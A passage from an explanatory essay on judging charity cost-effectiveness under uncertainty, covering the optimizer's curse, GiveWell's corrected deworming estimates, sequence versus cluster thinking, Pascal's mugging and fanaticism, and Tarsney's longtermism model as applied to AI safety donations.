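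The defender's other replies were stronger. People who rank projects by gut feeling also pick the ones they have overrated, and Christian Smith agreed that informal judgment doesn't remove the optimizer's curse. People can also overcorrect, worrying so much about uncertainty that reliable but mediocre projects always win. Most of Smith's advice, such as learning more and using several models, would be just as useful for projects picked at random, so it doesn't really address the curse.

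The defender asked for advice that applies only to projects chosen because they looked best. The reader who gave the coin example suggested looking harder for arguments against each option as the number of options grows. The defender agreed, but added that the estimate should go back up if the search finds little.

Christian Smith's objection is a good reason to distrust the exact adjusted figure, but it doesn't justify using the unadjusted one. The formula gives the unadjusted figure only when the prior is so wide that no value would be surprising, and hardly anyone holds such a prior about charities. A donor who can't defend one prior can try several and see whether the same project ranks first each time.

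GiveWell has taken a simpler approach. It wrote in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* that it already mostly deals with the curse by adjusting important inputs skeptically, though not consistently enough. For example, GiveWell has counted only 13 percent of the income gain found in the main study of deworming. Such adjustments can correct a ranking if the least reliable inputs are cut the most, but cutting every project's estimate by the same percentage would leave the ranking unchanged.

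### The deworming error

The best-documented case of a high estimate shrinking involves deworming, the treatment of children for parasitic worms. *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a major report that the Gates Foundation funded, put the cost of treating worms that spread through soil at $3.41 per DALY (disability-adjusted life year, roughly a year of healthy life). This made the treatment the second most cost-effective health program in the report. Crouch's 2010 case for a deworming charity started from a published figure of $3.40.

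GiveWell thought the figure looked too good and spent months corresponding with six scholars to get the spreadsheet behind it. In *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* (2011), GiveWell reported that the spreadsheet contained five errors. Correcting them raised the estimated cost to $326.43 per DALY, about 96 times the published figure.

Nearly all the benefit had come from a single symptom, cognitive impairment caused by roundworm. The calculation assumed that about 22 percent of Latin American children aged 5 to 14 had it, when the right figure was about 0.23 percent. Someone had confused children at risk with affected children and also applied the numbers to the wrong population. The calculation also rated the impairment about half as bad as death, because a standard reference work had swapped its severity score with another symptom's. The correct score was about a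 twentieth as large.

GiveWell had already found that a misplaced decimal point made the report's cost estimate for another worm disease, schistosomiasis, 100 times too low. The report gave $3.36 to $6.92 per DALY instead of $336 to $692.

Not every correction made deworming look worse. GiveWell later listed the figures it had reached along the way, including these:

| Version of the estimate | Cost per DALY |
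|---|---|
| As published | $3.41 |
| One severity score corrected | $23.92 |
| Four errors corrected | $529 |
| All five errors corrected | $326 |
| Long-term benefits included | $138 |
| Separate estimate by Jonah Sinick, a GiveWell volunteer | $82.54 |

Sinick also estimated that treating schistosomiasis costs $28 to $70 per DALY, about a tenth of the report's corrected figure, mainly because researchers had come to consider the disease more harmful. GiveWell's best estimate for deworming was $30 to $80 per DALY, and it still considered deworming highly promising. When David Barry re-estimated deworming for GiveWell's blog in 2013, he said he could easily be persuaded that his figures were off by a factor of five in either direction.

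### How much the record proves

The deworming case fits the optimizer's curse well. The errors were careless and could have raised or lowered the estimate, and they ended up in one of the highest estimates in the report. A GiveWell employee wrote in the comments that more extreme estimates probably contain more extreme errors.

But GiveWell chose this estimate partly because it looked suspicious, so the size of the error isn't typical. Crouch added that GiveWell deliberately looks for flaws, and that someone looking equally hard for missing benefits might find those too. He suggested several, including effects on education and HIV. Beckstead still thought there was a 90 percent chance that simple errors would not put another highly rated estimate in the report off by a factor of 100, down from perhaps 97 percent before. His confidence that they would not put it off by a factor of ten fell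 from 90 percent to 70.

Re-examining better-tested programs has led to smaller changes. In *A dozen doubts about GiveWell's numbers*, the Happier Lives Institute, a charity evaluator that focuses on well-being, recalculated GiveWell's estimate for the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets. Making most of its proposed changes together lowered the estimated effect by 29 percent. It also found that GiveWell's deworming model assumed income gains would last 40 years without shrinking, which conflicted with data from the main study the model used.

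These cases probably make downward corrections look more common than they are. If an error had made deworming look a hundred times worse than it was, the program would have ranked near the bottom, and few people would have checked it.

Correcting the student's risk figure made AI safety work look better, while correcting Sempere's conversion made it look worse. Neither correction is evidence about the curse, because nobody had picked those estimates for being the highest in a group.

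A funder could test for the optimizer's curse by asking a second team to estimate its ten highest-rated grants and ten others picked at random, without showing them the original figures. If the second team's estimates are lower for both groups, the first team was probably more optimistic in general. If they are much lower only for the top ten, those grants probably ranked highest partly because the first team overestimated them. The test would miss any error that both teams make, such as the same wrong guess about how much risk research can remove.

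## Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

A donor can guard against mistakes that evaluators share by also considering evidence from outside the estimate, such as what experts think of the plan and how similar plans have turned out. Karnofsky's June 2014 GiveWell essay, *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, discusses how to weigh that evidence against a calculation.

Sequence thinking means making a decision with a single model of the world. A donor breaks the decision into questions, makes a best guess at each answer and accepts the conclusion that follows. Cluster thinking means considering the decision from several perspectives and weighing the conclusions that each one implies. A perspective can be a detailed model or a crude observation, such as the observation that similar plans have usually failed.

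Sequence thinking and cluster thinking both use expected-value calculations, and both can take account of the same facts, so the distinction is not between calculation and intuition. A cluster thinker also works out the cost per life saved, but treats the result as one perspective among several.

### Robustness and the cap

In cluster thinking, a perspective's influence depends on its robustness, which is how unlikely its conclusion is to change with more information and better models. A conclusion can be robust without a precise estimate behind it. Someone who can buy Apple stock at half its market price can be confident that this is a good idea without knowing next year's price. The published estimate of the cost of deworming, by contrast, was given to the cent but was badly wrong.

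Cluster thinking limits the influence of any perspective that isn't robust, however large the effect it implies. In GiveWell's example, a very uncertain argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as global poverty gets no more weight than if the figure were 10 times. Discounting the estimate for uncertainty would not impose the same limit, since even a 99.9 percent discount would leave animal welfare 100 times as promising.

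Cluster thinkers often apply what Karnofsky calls "regression to normality." The stranger the action an argument recommends, the more robust the argument has to be before they act on it.

### Vaccines or space colonization

Karnofsky's main example compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one that does basic research to make space colonization more likely. A sequence thinker estimates how many lives each charity saves per dollar and then applies discounts.

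| Reason for the discount | Vaccines | Space colonization |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic costs and evidence | 50% | |
| Speculative calculation | | 95% |
| Doubts about the organization | 50% | 75% |
| Experts prefer the vaccine charity | | 80% |
| Charities like the vaccine charity have a better record | | 95% |
| Share of the estimate left | 1/4 | 1/8,000 |

In the example, the space charity comes out ahead even after these seemingly severe discounts. It does so whenever its original estimate is more than 2,000 times as high as the alternative's, and estimates of how many people might live in space vary by far more than that.

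A cluster thinker starts from the same facts and chooses vaccines. The estimate for vaccines is high and probably not far off, which counts heavily in their favor. The space charity's higher estimate counts for it, but only a little because it is so uncertain. The donor is also fairly confident that the vaccine charity is better run, that experts prefer it, and that similar charities have a better record. The sequence thinker used these facts too, but only as multipliers.

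### An AI safety grant

Suppose a grant is expected to lower existential risk at a cost of $100 million per basis point. If the donor counts only present lives, the grant looks 40 times as good as malaria nets before the discounts from the example and a fiftieth as good after them. If the donor also counts 10¹⁴ future lives, it looks 500,000 times as good before the discounts and 250 times as good after them. A sequence thinker's choice between the grant and nets therefore depends on whether they count future lives.

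The jump from 40 to 500,000 makes little difference to a cluster thinker. The estimate favors the grant but isn't robust, because nobody has measured how much risk such research removes. Trials show that nets save lives, which is robust evidence for them. The record of research on the safety of future technologies may also favor nets, although nobody has counted the failures.

Other perspectives favor the grant. Many AI researchers take the danger seriously, though that doesn't show that a grant would help. Karnofsky also believes in taking precautions against the most threatening risks anyone can think of, and gives this as a reason to work on global catastrophic risks even without a precise estimate.

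So a donor who uses cluster thinking won't automatically choose nets. They might fund a well-run program whose past trainees have done useful work, and reject an untested team with a much higher expected-value estimate. Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, denies that his approach rules out charities that try to prevent extinction. He thinks a donor who knows the people and the issues well can be justified in backing a project with a very small estimated chance of success.

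### One bad link

Karnofsky's first argument for cluster thinking is that a single mistake can make the conclusion of a long chain of reasoning badly wrong. The economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) depends on ten propositions, each of which he considered 50 to 80 percent likely. At 65 percent each, the chance that all ten are true is about 1.3 percent. If one of them really has a probability of 1 in 100,000, that estimate is 65,000 times too high.

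Karnofsky expects such errors to make unusual actions look better than they are. He is right about forgotten conditions, since each added condition can only lower the chance of success. But an estimate can also leave out other ways to succeed. Safety research, for example, might fail at its main aim and still give regulators a useful test for dangerous models. Inputs can also be wrong in either direction, and the student's estimate understated the risk of AI catastrophe.

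### Does combining models improve forecasts?

Karnofsky also argues that cluster thinking is closer to how successful forecasters work. They combine several models and don't let any one dominate. He says that if one part of a forecasting system differed from the others by a factor of ten billion, the most likely explanation would be a coding error.

The evidence for combining forecasts is strong. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 50 years of research and concludes that combined forecasts are substantially more accurate on average than the individual forecasts. Accounts of this idea usually start with Francis Galton, who collected 787 guesses of an ox's weight in 1906 and found that the median was within nine pounds of the true weight. Medians and averages that trim the extremes also limit the influence of outlying forecasts, roughly as a cap does.

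However, the same research gives little support to Karnofsky's way of setting the weights. Wang and colleagues report that simple averages, which weight every forecast equally, are hard to beat, partly because estimating better weights introduces errors. Cluster thinkers instead weight perspectives by robustness, which they mostly judge by intuition.

Combining also helps little when the forecasts depend on the same information. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), AI forecasts became more accurate when three different models reviewed one another's work, but not when the three models were identical. In the 2022 existential risk tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. It did not beat simple trend extrapolation, however, and because both superforecasters and experts underestimated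 AI progress, pooling their forecasts couldn't remove that error. Expert opinion, past records and a sense of what is normal could all mislead a donor too if AI makes the future unlike the past.

A well-informed individual can sometimes do as well as a crowd. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Steinhardt and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated, while a group of superforecasters underestimated progress the most. Pooling views is a sensible default for a donor who knows little about AI, but less so for one who has studied it for years.

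Karnofsky also cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's distinction between "foxes", who draw on many ideas, and "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, an Overcoming Bias summary of Tetlock's study of political experts, reports that foxes predicted better than hedgehogs, who did worse than random guessing, but that statistical models extrapolating from past results beat both. Foxes' predictions got worse when Tetlock had them consider a range of scenarios first, apparently because they took unlikely ones too seriously.

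A later forecasting tournament provides weaker support. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 people who forecast 199 world events. Whether people described themselves as foxes or hedgehogs did not significantly predict their accuracy, but a single question about oneself is a crude measure, so this doesn't refute Tetlock's result. Scores on a test of open-minded thinking did predict accuracy, though the correlation was only 0.10. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* provides more direct evidence, reporting that training made forecasters 6 to 11 percent more accurate each year. The training taught people to use several reference classes and average different predictions, but also to avoid overconfidence and other errors, so it isn't clear how much the averaging helped.

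Combining perspectives can justify more confidence as well as more caution. If ten advisers have different evidence and each puts a plan's chance of success at 70 percent, their combined evidence supports a figure above 70. Forecasters therefore often "extremize" an average by moving it closer to 0 or 100 percent. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) gives an example based on Tetlock's tournaments, in which a group forecast of 30 percent becomes 15 or 10 percent. Similarly, if several unrelated perspectives each mildly favor a safety grant, a donor can be more confident in it than any one of them would justify.

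### Impaired judgment and unforeseen effects

A drunk person might come up with an argument that jumping from a height has enormous expected value. Discounting the argument because they are drunk won't help much, since they have to choose the discount while drunk. A firm rule against doing strange and dangerous things while drunk works better. Karnofsky thinks everyone needs some protection like this, because people easily overestimate how rational they are.

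The comparison supports firm limits on actions that could do serious harm, such as deceiving the public to prevent a catastrophe. It is less convincing for an ordinary research grant, because a funder can spend months on the decision and ask outsiders to check it, and a mistake usually only wastes money.

Karnofsky's other main argument is that the largest effects of a donation are often ones nobody has thought of. A model can include only the effects its author knows about. But he thinks expert opinion often predicts which conclusion the missing arguments would support, and that following ordinary morality tends to have good consequences nobody planned. Similarly, he argues that an amateur who thinks a stock is cheap should assume that professionals have already considered her reasons, however large the expected profit.

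He offers little evidence that these rules predict unforeseen effects, and they may work worst for unprecedented technology. The essay itself says that good predictions in radically unfamiliar situations require the deep understanding that sequence thinking helps people develop. The argument from markets also depends on how many capable people have already looked. That argument was weaker for AI safety in 2011, when the field was tiny, than it is in 2026.

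### Hidden weights

Anyone can check a chain of explicit guesses, but a cluster thinker may not be able to list every perspective or say how much each one counted. Karnofsky admits that when someone asks for reasons, the cluster thinker may offer a single unconvincing one. In the comments, Helen Toner pointed out that this looks a lot like rationalization, where a person whose argument fails produces another. Beckstead worried about doing this himself. With ten arguments for a view, he could lose one and feel safe because he had nine left. He thought a good cluster thinker should recheck the other arguments whenever one fails badly.

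Karnofsky agreed that the difference is hard to detect and said he had made mistakes in both directions. He added that people can also rationalize with a formula, since they can often adjust the guesses until they get the answer they want. That is true, though others can see the guesses and challenge them. He also acknowledged that regression to normality has a further danger, since what a society considers normal can be badly wrong.

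### Ignoring real differences in scale

Robert Wiblin, another commenter, imagined a donor who believes nothing exists beyond the solar system. The donor gives a space colonization charity the highest possible score for its potential impact but still prefers a charity that helps people on Earth. Astronomers then discover 100 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each. The known universe now has 10²² times as many stars, but the space charity already has the highest score, so the donor's choice doesn't change.

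Karnofsky replied that this could be rational, and it could be if the donor has no idea whether the charity affects colonization at all. But the number of stars would then be a robust fact, while the charity's effect would remain a guess. Capping the product of the two discards good information about the number of stars because the charity's effect is uncertain.

Beckstead feared that trivial but certain considerations, such as rudeness or breaking company policy, could outweigh an uncertain danger of a nuclear meltdown. He also worried that a transparent, well-run opera charity might beat an average vaccination charity. Karnofsky answered that certainty only limits how much an argument can count, so a moderately certain one can still matter a lot if the stakes are high. Only extremely uncertain arguments can never matter much. This answers the opera example, since the benefits of vaccines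 are well established, but it doesn't fully answer the meltdown example, where the person deciding may only be able to guess at the danger.

Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking leads to fewer mistakes, but that they happen when the stakes are highest. Suppose a grant is worth 1 according to nine models and 1,000 according to a tenth model, and each model is equally likely to be right. The median of 1 is right nine times out of ten, but the expected value is about 101. Forecasters do well in tournaments by being close most of the time, so tournament results can't show whether a donor should ignore the tenth model. Karnofsky disagreed that cluster thinking improves only the typical outcome, because he thought actions like the drunk person's jump were clearly irrational and not just usually mistaken.

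### Could one complete model do the same work?

A sequence thinker can include expert opinion and past records in the model and use ranges instead of single guesses. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* tries to represent disagreements between experts in one model, noting that one expert may say 15 percent and another 80.

Ranges cover uncertainty about the inputs in a model but not about inputs that nobody thought to include. The sequence thinker can add a probability that the whole model is wrong, but this doesn't produce a cap. If a grant is worth 50 million times as much as nets according to a model with a 1 percent chance of being right, the grant is still worth at least 500,000 times as much. A single model can reproduce the cap only if its chance of being right falls as fast as its estimates grow. Whether it falls that fast was also the main dispute over Karnofsky's 2011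 formula.

Extreme ratios can also come from an unfair comparison. Carl Shulman noted that people often count effects on future generations for one cause but not for another. He expected the gap to fall well below ten orders of magnitude if people made the most ambitious plausible case for each cause. Karnofsky agreed that this would narrow the gap but was unsure by how much. He also said cluster thinking had made him doubt claims of enormous differences before he had considered such indirect effects, so he had reached a reasonable view with less work.

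### The formal note

*Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* tries to express cluster thinking mathematically. Each model gives an expected value for an action, with a standard deviation for how much that value might change if the model were improved. If the errors are normally distributed and uncorrelated, the combined value is an average of the models' expected values, weighted by the inverse of each model's variance, as in the 2011 formula.

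A bet that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads has an expected value of $50. An investment that pays $100 if an unfamiliar business succeeds has the same expected value if the investor guesses that the business has a 50 percent chance. Karnofsky thinks the investor should still treat the two differently. If only a third of the investor's past bets have paid off, that record should barely affect the value of the coin bet but could be a good reason to turn down the investment.

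He illustrates the method in *Worked example of the framework used in "Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty"* (2014). In the example, Alice can invest $1,000 in a friend's startup. She guesses that it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming worth $20 billion, which would make her share worth $20,000 on average. The estimate based on the records of similar investors is $1,454, and the estimate based on the opinions of two friends is $500. The table shows the combined result and how it changes if Alice alters her optimistic model. Karnofsky gave the mean values later, in the comments on the essay.

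| Alice's optimistic model | Combined median | Combined mean |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $960 | $5,289 |
| Claims $10⁵⁰ but is much vaguer | $896 | $5,310 |
| Much more robust | $6,569 | $11,674 |

Making the claim astronomically larger and vaguer has almost no effect, while making it more robust has a large effect. However, the original median is a small loss on Alice's $1,000, and the mean is a fivefold gain. Karnofsky used medians because the distributions have such long tails that the means are unrealistically high. But someone maximizing expected value needs the mean, so the example doesn't show that Alice should keep her money.

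The results also depend on how the models are combined. Karnofsky's method treats them as sources of information about the same quantity, so a very vague model barely changes the combined estimate. Beckstead suggested giving each model a probability of being right and averaging their values. If the model that gives a value of $10⁵⁰ has a one in a million chance of being right, the average is at least $10⁴⁴ and the estimate is no longer capped.

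Neither method fits every case. Beckstead tried Karnofsky's formula on one model that gives 1,000 with a standard deviation of 10 and another that gives 10,000 with a standard deviation of 100. The result is 1,089, which is practically impossible under either model. Karnofsky defended it, but Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, argued that when two models with such small standard deviations give such different results, one of them is badly wrong. He advised going back to look for the mistake. That is often better than any formula, though it takes time and the donor may not find the mistake. Karnofsky himself said that the formal model might be badly flawed and was poorly suited to making real decisions.

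### Exploring and deciding

Karnofsky preferred cluster thinking for final decisions but wrote that the world needs more sequence thinking. He thought effective altruists gave too little weight to what seems normal, while most people gave it far too much. A chain of reasoning lets people follow an idea past conventional wisdom, and others can then find the weakest step in the reasoning. He said GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates had probably been more useful for raising questions than for ranking charities.

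He also admitted that he had at first resisted several ideas he later considered extremely important, including the advantages of giving in poor countries, the benefits of letting people move abroad to work, and other effective altruists' views about the worst global catastrophic risks. Each had looked to him like a naive chain of logic, and he had underestimated how much research was behind it. This is evidence against using cluster thinking too early, since an argument can look fragile just because the donor hasn't studied it.

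Karnofsky proposed exploring with sequence thinking and deciding with cluster thinking. He made an exception for promising new ideas, which he thought were usually flawed but often contained an important insight. A funder can support an organization built on such an idea if the organization will test and improve it, and if the funding doesn't displace better opportunities. For AI safety, this favors a small grant to a team that will check its own assumptions over a large grant that makes sense only if the original estimate is right. Dividing a budget among worldviews is a related approach.

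There has been little further work on the distinction, and some people now use it more loosely. After an effective altruism conference, one participant described the other attendees as sequence thinkers because they kept saying that a policy success would be useless without some further, harder success. The participant, who preferred cluster thinking, could imagine the policy helping even if the harder part failed. Someone replied that a sequence thinker could add that possibility to the model, which is correct under Karnofsky's definitions. Leaving out a route to success is a mistake in the model, and adding it can raise the estimate for a safety grant without a cap or a change of method.

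## Small probabilities of enormous value

Cluster thinkers limit how much an uncertain argument can count. A donor who simply maximizes expected value sets no such limit, so even a tiny chance of a large enough benefit outweighs any certain good. Philosophers call this view fanaticism. AI safety donors can look like fanatics because a single donation has almost no chance of preventing a catastrophe.

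### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky named the best-known example in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if he doesn't get it. The arrows are a notation for enormous numbers. Even 3↑↑↑3, with one fewer arrow, is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) more than 7 trillion levels high.

The threat is absurdly unlikely, but a few symbols can express a gigantic number, so the number of victims threatened can grow much faster than the probability of the threat falls. That number multiplied by any probability a person might reasonably assign is still unimaginably large. Yudkowsky would have refused to pay but couldn't find a principle that justified refusing. He worried that an AI built to follow such calculations would not recognize the answer as ridiculous.

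*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) uses a promise instead of a threat, and smaller numbers. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day of life. He thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his word, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days. The expected gain is 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet. The offer involves no infinite values, so he can't reject it by doubting the mathematics of infinity.

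One common reply is that paying might just as easily cause the disaster, so the possibilities cancel out. But they would have to cancel exactly, because even a tiny difference in probability, multiplied by numbers this large, gives an enormous result. Karnofsky's 2011 formula also justifies refusing the mugger, but only with a prior that makes huge benefits practically impossible.

Another idea is to allow for mistakes in estimating tiny probabilities. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, imagines that half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, and that Pascal can't tell them apart. The right estimate for any mugger is then the average, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. If a mugger seems relatively honest and Pascal guesses 10⁻¹⁶, he should halve his estimate. If a mugger seems especially dishonest and he guesses 10⁻²⁰, he should multiply it by about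 5,000. Allowing for mistakes can make Pascal reject some offers, but a mugger can always get around this by promising more.

### The devil's 50,000 offers

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that every decision rule that avoids the fanaticism of expected value has another serious drawback.

In one thought experiment, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9 percent chance of working. Then he offers a hundred years with a slightly lower probability, and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by a thousandth of its value, which seems like an excellent deal. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

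Beckstead and Thomas call someone who accepts every swap reckless, which is nearly the same as fanatical. Someone who stops must at some point refuse any increase in the prize, however large, to avoid a tiny drop in its probability, which they call timidity. The only other option is to hold that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. That means giving up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

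Timidity makes sense if there is an upper limit on how good things can be. But then the value of helping people today depends on how close the world is to that limit. If billions of wonderful lives in a distant galaxy have brought the world near the limit, relieving poverty on Earth adds almost no value.

Timid people can also favor long shots. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that past generations faked the records and that history was in fact terrible. They compare a policy that would modestly help everyone alive if the records are true with one that would help only a few people, and only if the records are fake. If value has an upper limit, the second policy can rank higher, because only a world with a terrible past has much room for improvement.

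Recklessness causes different problems. In the St. Petersburg gamble, a person has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on forever, so the expected value is infinite. A reckless person prefers the gamble to every prize they could win, so they would always want to trade their winnings for another try. With minimal further assumptions, they must also prefer any chance, however small, of an infinite benefit over any finite good.

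### Wilkinson's defense

Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues that fanaticism is the least bad option. He starts with a choice between two charities for a $2,000 donation. One would certainly save a life with it. The other studies how to run minds on an exotic form of matter in the distant future, and has a minute chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. He admits that choosing the research seems wrong to him too, but he doesn't trust intuitions about small probabilities. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in 1,000,000.

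His main arguments concern the consequences of rejecting fanaticism. Suppose someone prefers a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a vast number of people to saving one person for certain, but wouldn't give up saving a thousand people for certain for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving any number. If we multiply the numbers of people in the first choice by 1,000, this person's preference reverses, though the choice has the same structure. They could avoid this by refusing to give up any certain good, however small, for a one-in-a-trillion chance of anything. But then there must be two probabilities, as close together as we like, where no benefit at the lower one, however large, is better than even a trivial benefit at the higher one.

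Wilkinson also argues that under many ways of rejecting fanaticism, the choice between charities depends on events that neither charity can affect. For example, someone who puts an upper limit on value might have to study how well people lived in ancient Egypt before deciding where to give.

These are real drawbacks, but a donor may find them easier to accept than giving a mugger five dollars. Wilkinson's arguments show that a tidy rule for refusing the mugger will give strange answers elsewhere, but not that refusing him is a mistake.

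### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The most direct way to refuse such gambles is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of it. Monton argues that maximizing expected value works well over many repetitions, but a person lives only once and makes too few decisions for the gains and losses to average out. Wilkinson replies that this argument applies better to choices about one's own life than to choices about the world, because the world's fate depends on decisions by huge numbers of people, whose results can average out.

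The simple version of the rule, which ignores all tiny probabilities, fails because people can divide outcomes as finely as they like. A 50 percent chance of ten more happy years covers countless specific ways those years might go, each with a tiny probability. Ignoring all of them would make the ten years worthless. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the extreme best and worst ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. But if the threshold is 1 in 100,000, a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough benefit still beats any certain good, while a 0.9 in 100,000 chance counts for almost nothing.

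In a working paper for the Global Priorities Institute, Petra Kosonen argues that discounting small probabilities protects people from Pascal's mugging but doesn't defeat longtermism. For AI safety, much depends on which probability the donor discounts. If a donation lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10 percent to 9.999999 percent, neither catastrophe nor survival is improbable enough to ignore, so the donation still has value. It becomes worthless only if the donor ignores the tiny chance of personally making a difference.

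Ignoring probabilities below some threshold affects estimates that include future lives more than estimates that count only the present population. Someone who ignores probabilities below one in a million, and assigns a lower probability than that to digital minds filling the galaxy, would exclude most of the largest estimates in the literature. They would still count all 8 billion people alive now.

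### Is AI safety a mugging?

Forecasts of AI catastrophe mostly range from a few tenths of a percent to 25 percent, and few people would call it fanatical to worry about a danger that likely. A single donation is much less likely to make a difference. At $100 million per basis point of risk reduction, $10,000 lowers the risk by a ten-thousandth of a basis point, or a probability of 10⁻⁸. With 8 billion people at stake, this saves 80 lives in expectation, compared with two if the money goes to malaria nets at $5,000 per life, but the donation has only a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding whether humanity survives.

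One chance in 100 million is still 100 million times as likely as Bostrom's mugger keeping his promise. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* gives an example that sounds more like existential risk work. A man in a pub warns Pascal of a secret plague. He says that a brewery which also makes vaccines needs £2 to pay its electricity bill, so Pascal should buy him a pint. Pascal gives the plague a one-in-a-billion chance and the rest of the story a one-in-a-million chance, for a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁵. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation. Pascal reckons it would still save a tenth of a life in expectation if humanity were 99 percent likely to go extinct later anyway.

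If only people alive today count, the pint saves 0.000008 lives, or one life per £250,000, and nets are a far better buy. The $10,000 donation is a better buy than nets even without counting future people. Unlike the pint, then, it doesn't need an astronomical payoff to make up for its low probability, but the $100 million price does have to be roughly right.

The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry on *Pascal's mugging* compares existential risk work to voting. Suppose a vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a national election, and the better candidate would make 300 million people $1,000 better off each. The vote's expected value to the country is then $30,000, though it will almost certainly not change the result. Few people would consider it fanatical to vote for that reason. The 2015 post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* favors ignoring some small probabilities,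 but it also objects to calling every argument with low odds and high stakes a mugging.

The comparison is a good answer to the complaint that 10⁻⁸ is too small to care about, but it does less to support the number itself. Polls and past elections show roughly how often a few votes decide the result, whereas the donor's 10⁻⁸ comes from dividing a donation by a guessed price. Russell adds a reason to suspect that such figures are too high. If someone is equally likely to overestimate a small probability tenfold, get it right or underestimate it tenfold, the estimates for a true probability of 10⁻⁸ will average 3.7 × 10⁻⁸.

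### One donor or the whole field

If 100,000 people each give $10,000, together they spend $1 billion and, at the same price, remove ten basis points of risk. That is a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing extinction. But if each of them ignores probabilities below one in a million, none of them will give, because a donation must be at least $1 million to reach that threshold at this price. A foundation with the same $1 billion and the same threshold would fund the work. It makes little sense for the value of a safety program to depend on whether its money comes from one donor or 100,000.

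So the field's chance of success is the better one to use when judging whether a probability is too small to count at all. The estimate of a donation's value still needs the donor's own probability, though. If other people are going to spend the $1 billion anyway, another $10,000 adds only about 10⁻⁸ to the chance of success, and a donor who claimed the field's whole 1 in 1,000 would overestimate the donation's value 100,000-fold. And if the field's work is useless, a donation to it achieves nothing, however large the field is.

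### Tarsney's model

At some prices, the case for safety work depends on very unlikely futures. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney compares spending $1 million on reducing existential risk with spending it on global health, which he assumes would provide 10,000 years of healthy life. He chooses most of his inputs to be unfavorable to longtermism.

Tarsney first estimates how much $1 million could raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. He assumes that if everyone on Earth spent that entire time working on survival, they could raise the chance by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that labor, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. At that rate, one basis point would cost $5 quadrillion, 50 million times the $100 million in the example above. Tarsney considers this estimate far too pessimistic.

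Next he asks how long the benefit would last. Another catastrophe might destroy humanity later. Or if humanity had died out, another civilization might eventually have taken its place. After either event, it no longer matters whether humanity survived the first thousand years. If r is the yearly rate of such events, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). For a civilization that stays on Earth, the value of the spending is then

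p × v × ∫ e^(−rt) dt

where p is the 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and v is the value of a year of civilization, which Tarsney puts at 6 billion years of healthy life. The integral runs from the end of the thousand years until Earth becomes uninhabitable, about 500 million years later. Unless r is extremely small, the result is close to pv/r. With r at 1 in 10,000, it comes to 1.2 years of healthy life, compared with 10,000 from the health program.

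In his other model, people start settling space after the thousand years and spread at a tenth of the speed of light, with an average of 300 million people per star. The number of stars they reach grows with the cube of time. The table shows the value of the safety spending as a multiple of the value of the health spending.

| Yearly rate of nullifying events | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles space |
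|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 450 billion |

In the space model, safety has the higher expected value if the rate is below about 1.35 in 10,000 per year, which Tarsney finds plausible but not obvious. In the Earth model, the rate has to be below about 1.2 in 100 million per year, which is extremely demanding.

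Nobody knows which model is right, and averaging over the possibilities changes the answer. Suppose someone is 99.9 percent sure that humanity will stay on Earth with a rate of 1 in 10,000, and assigns a 0.1 percent chance to it settling space with a rate of 1 in a million. The safety spending is then about 47,000 times as good as the health spending, and almost all of that advantage comes from the 0.1 percent chance of settling space. Assigning that future a chance of about 1 in 47 million would make the two kinds of spending equally good.

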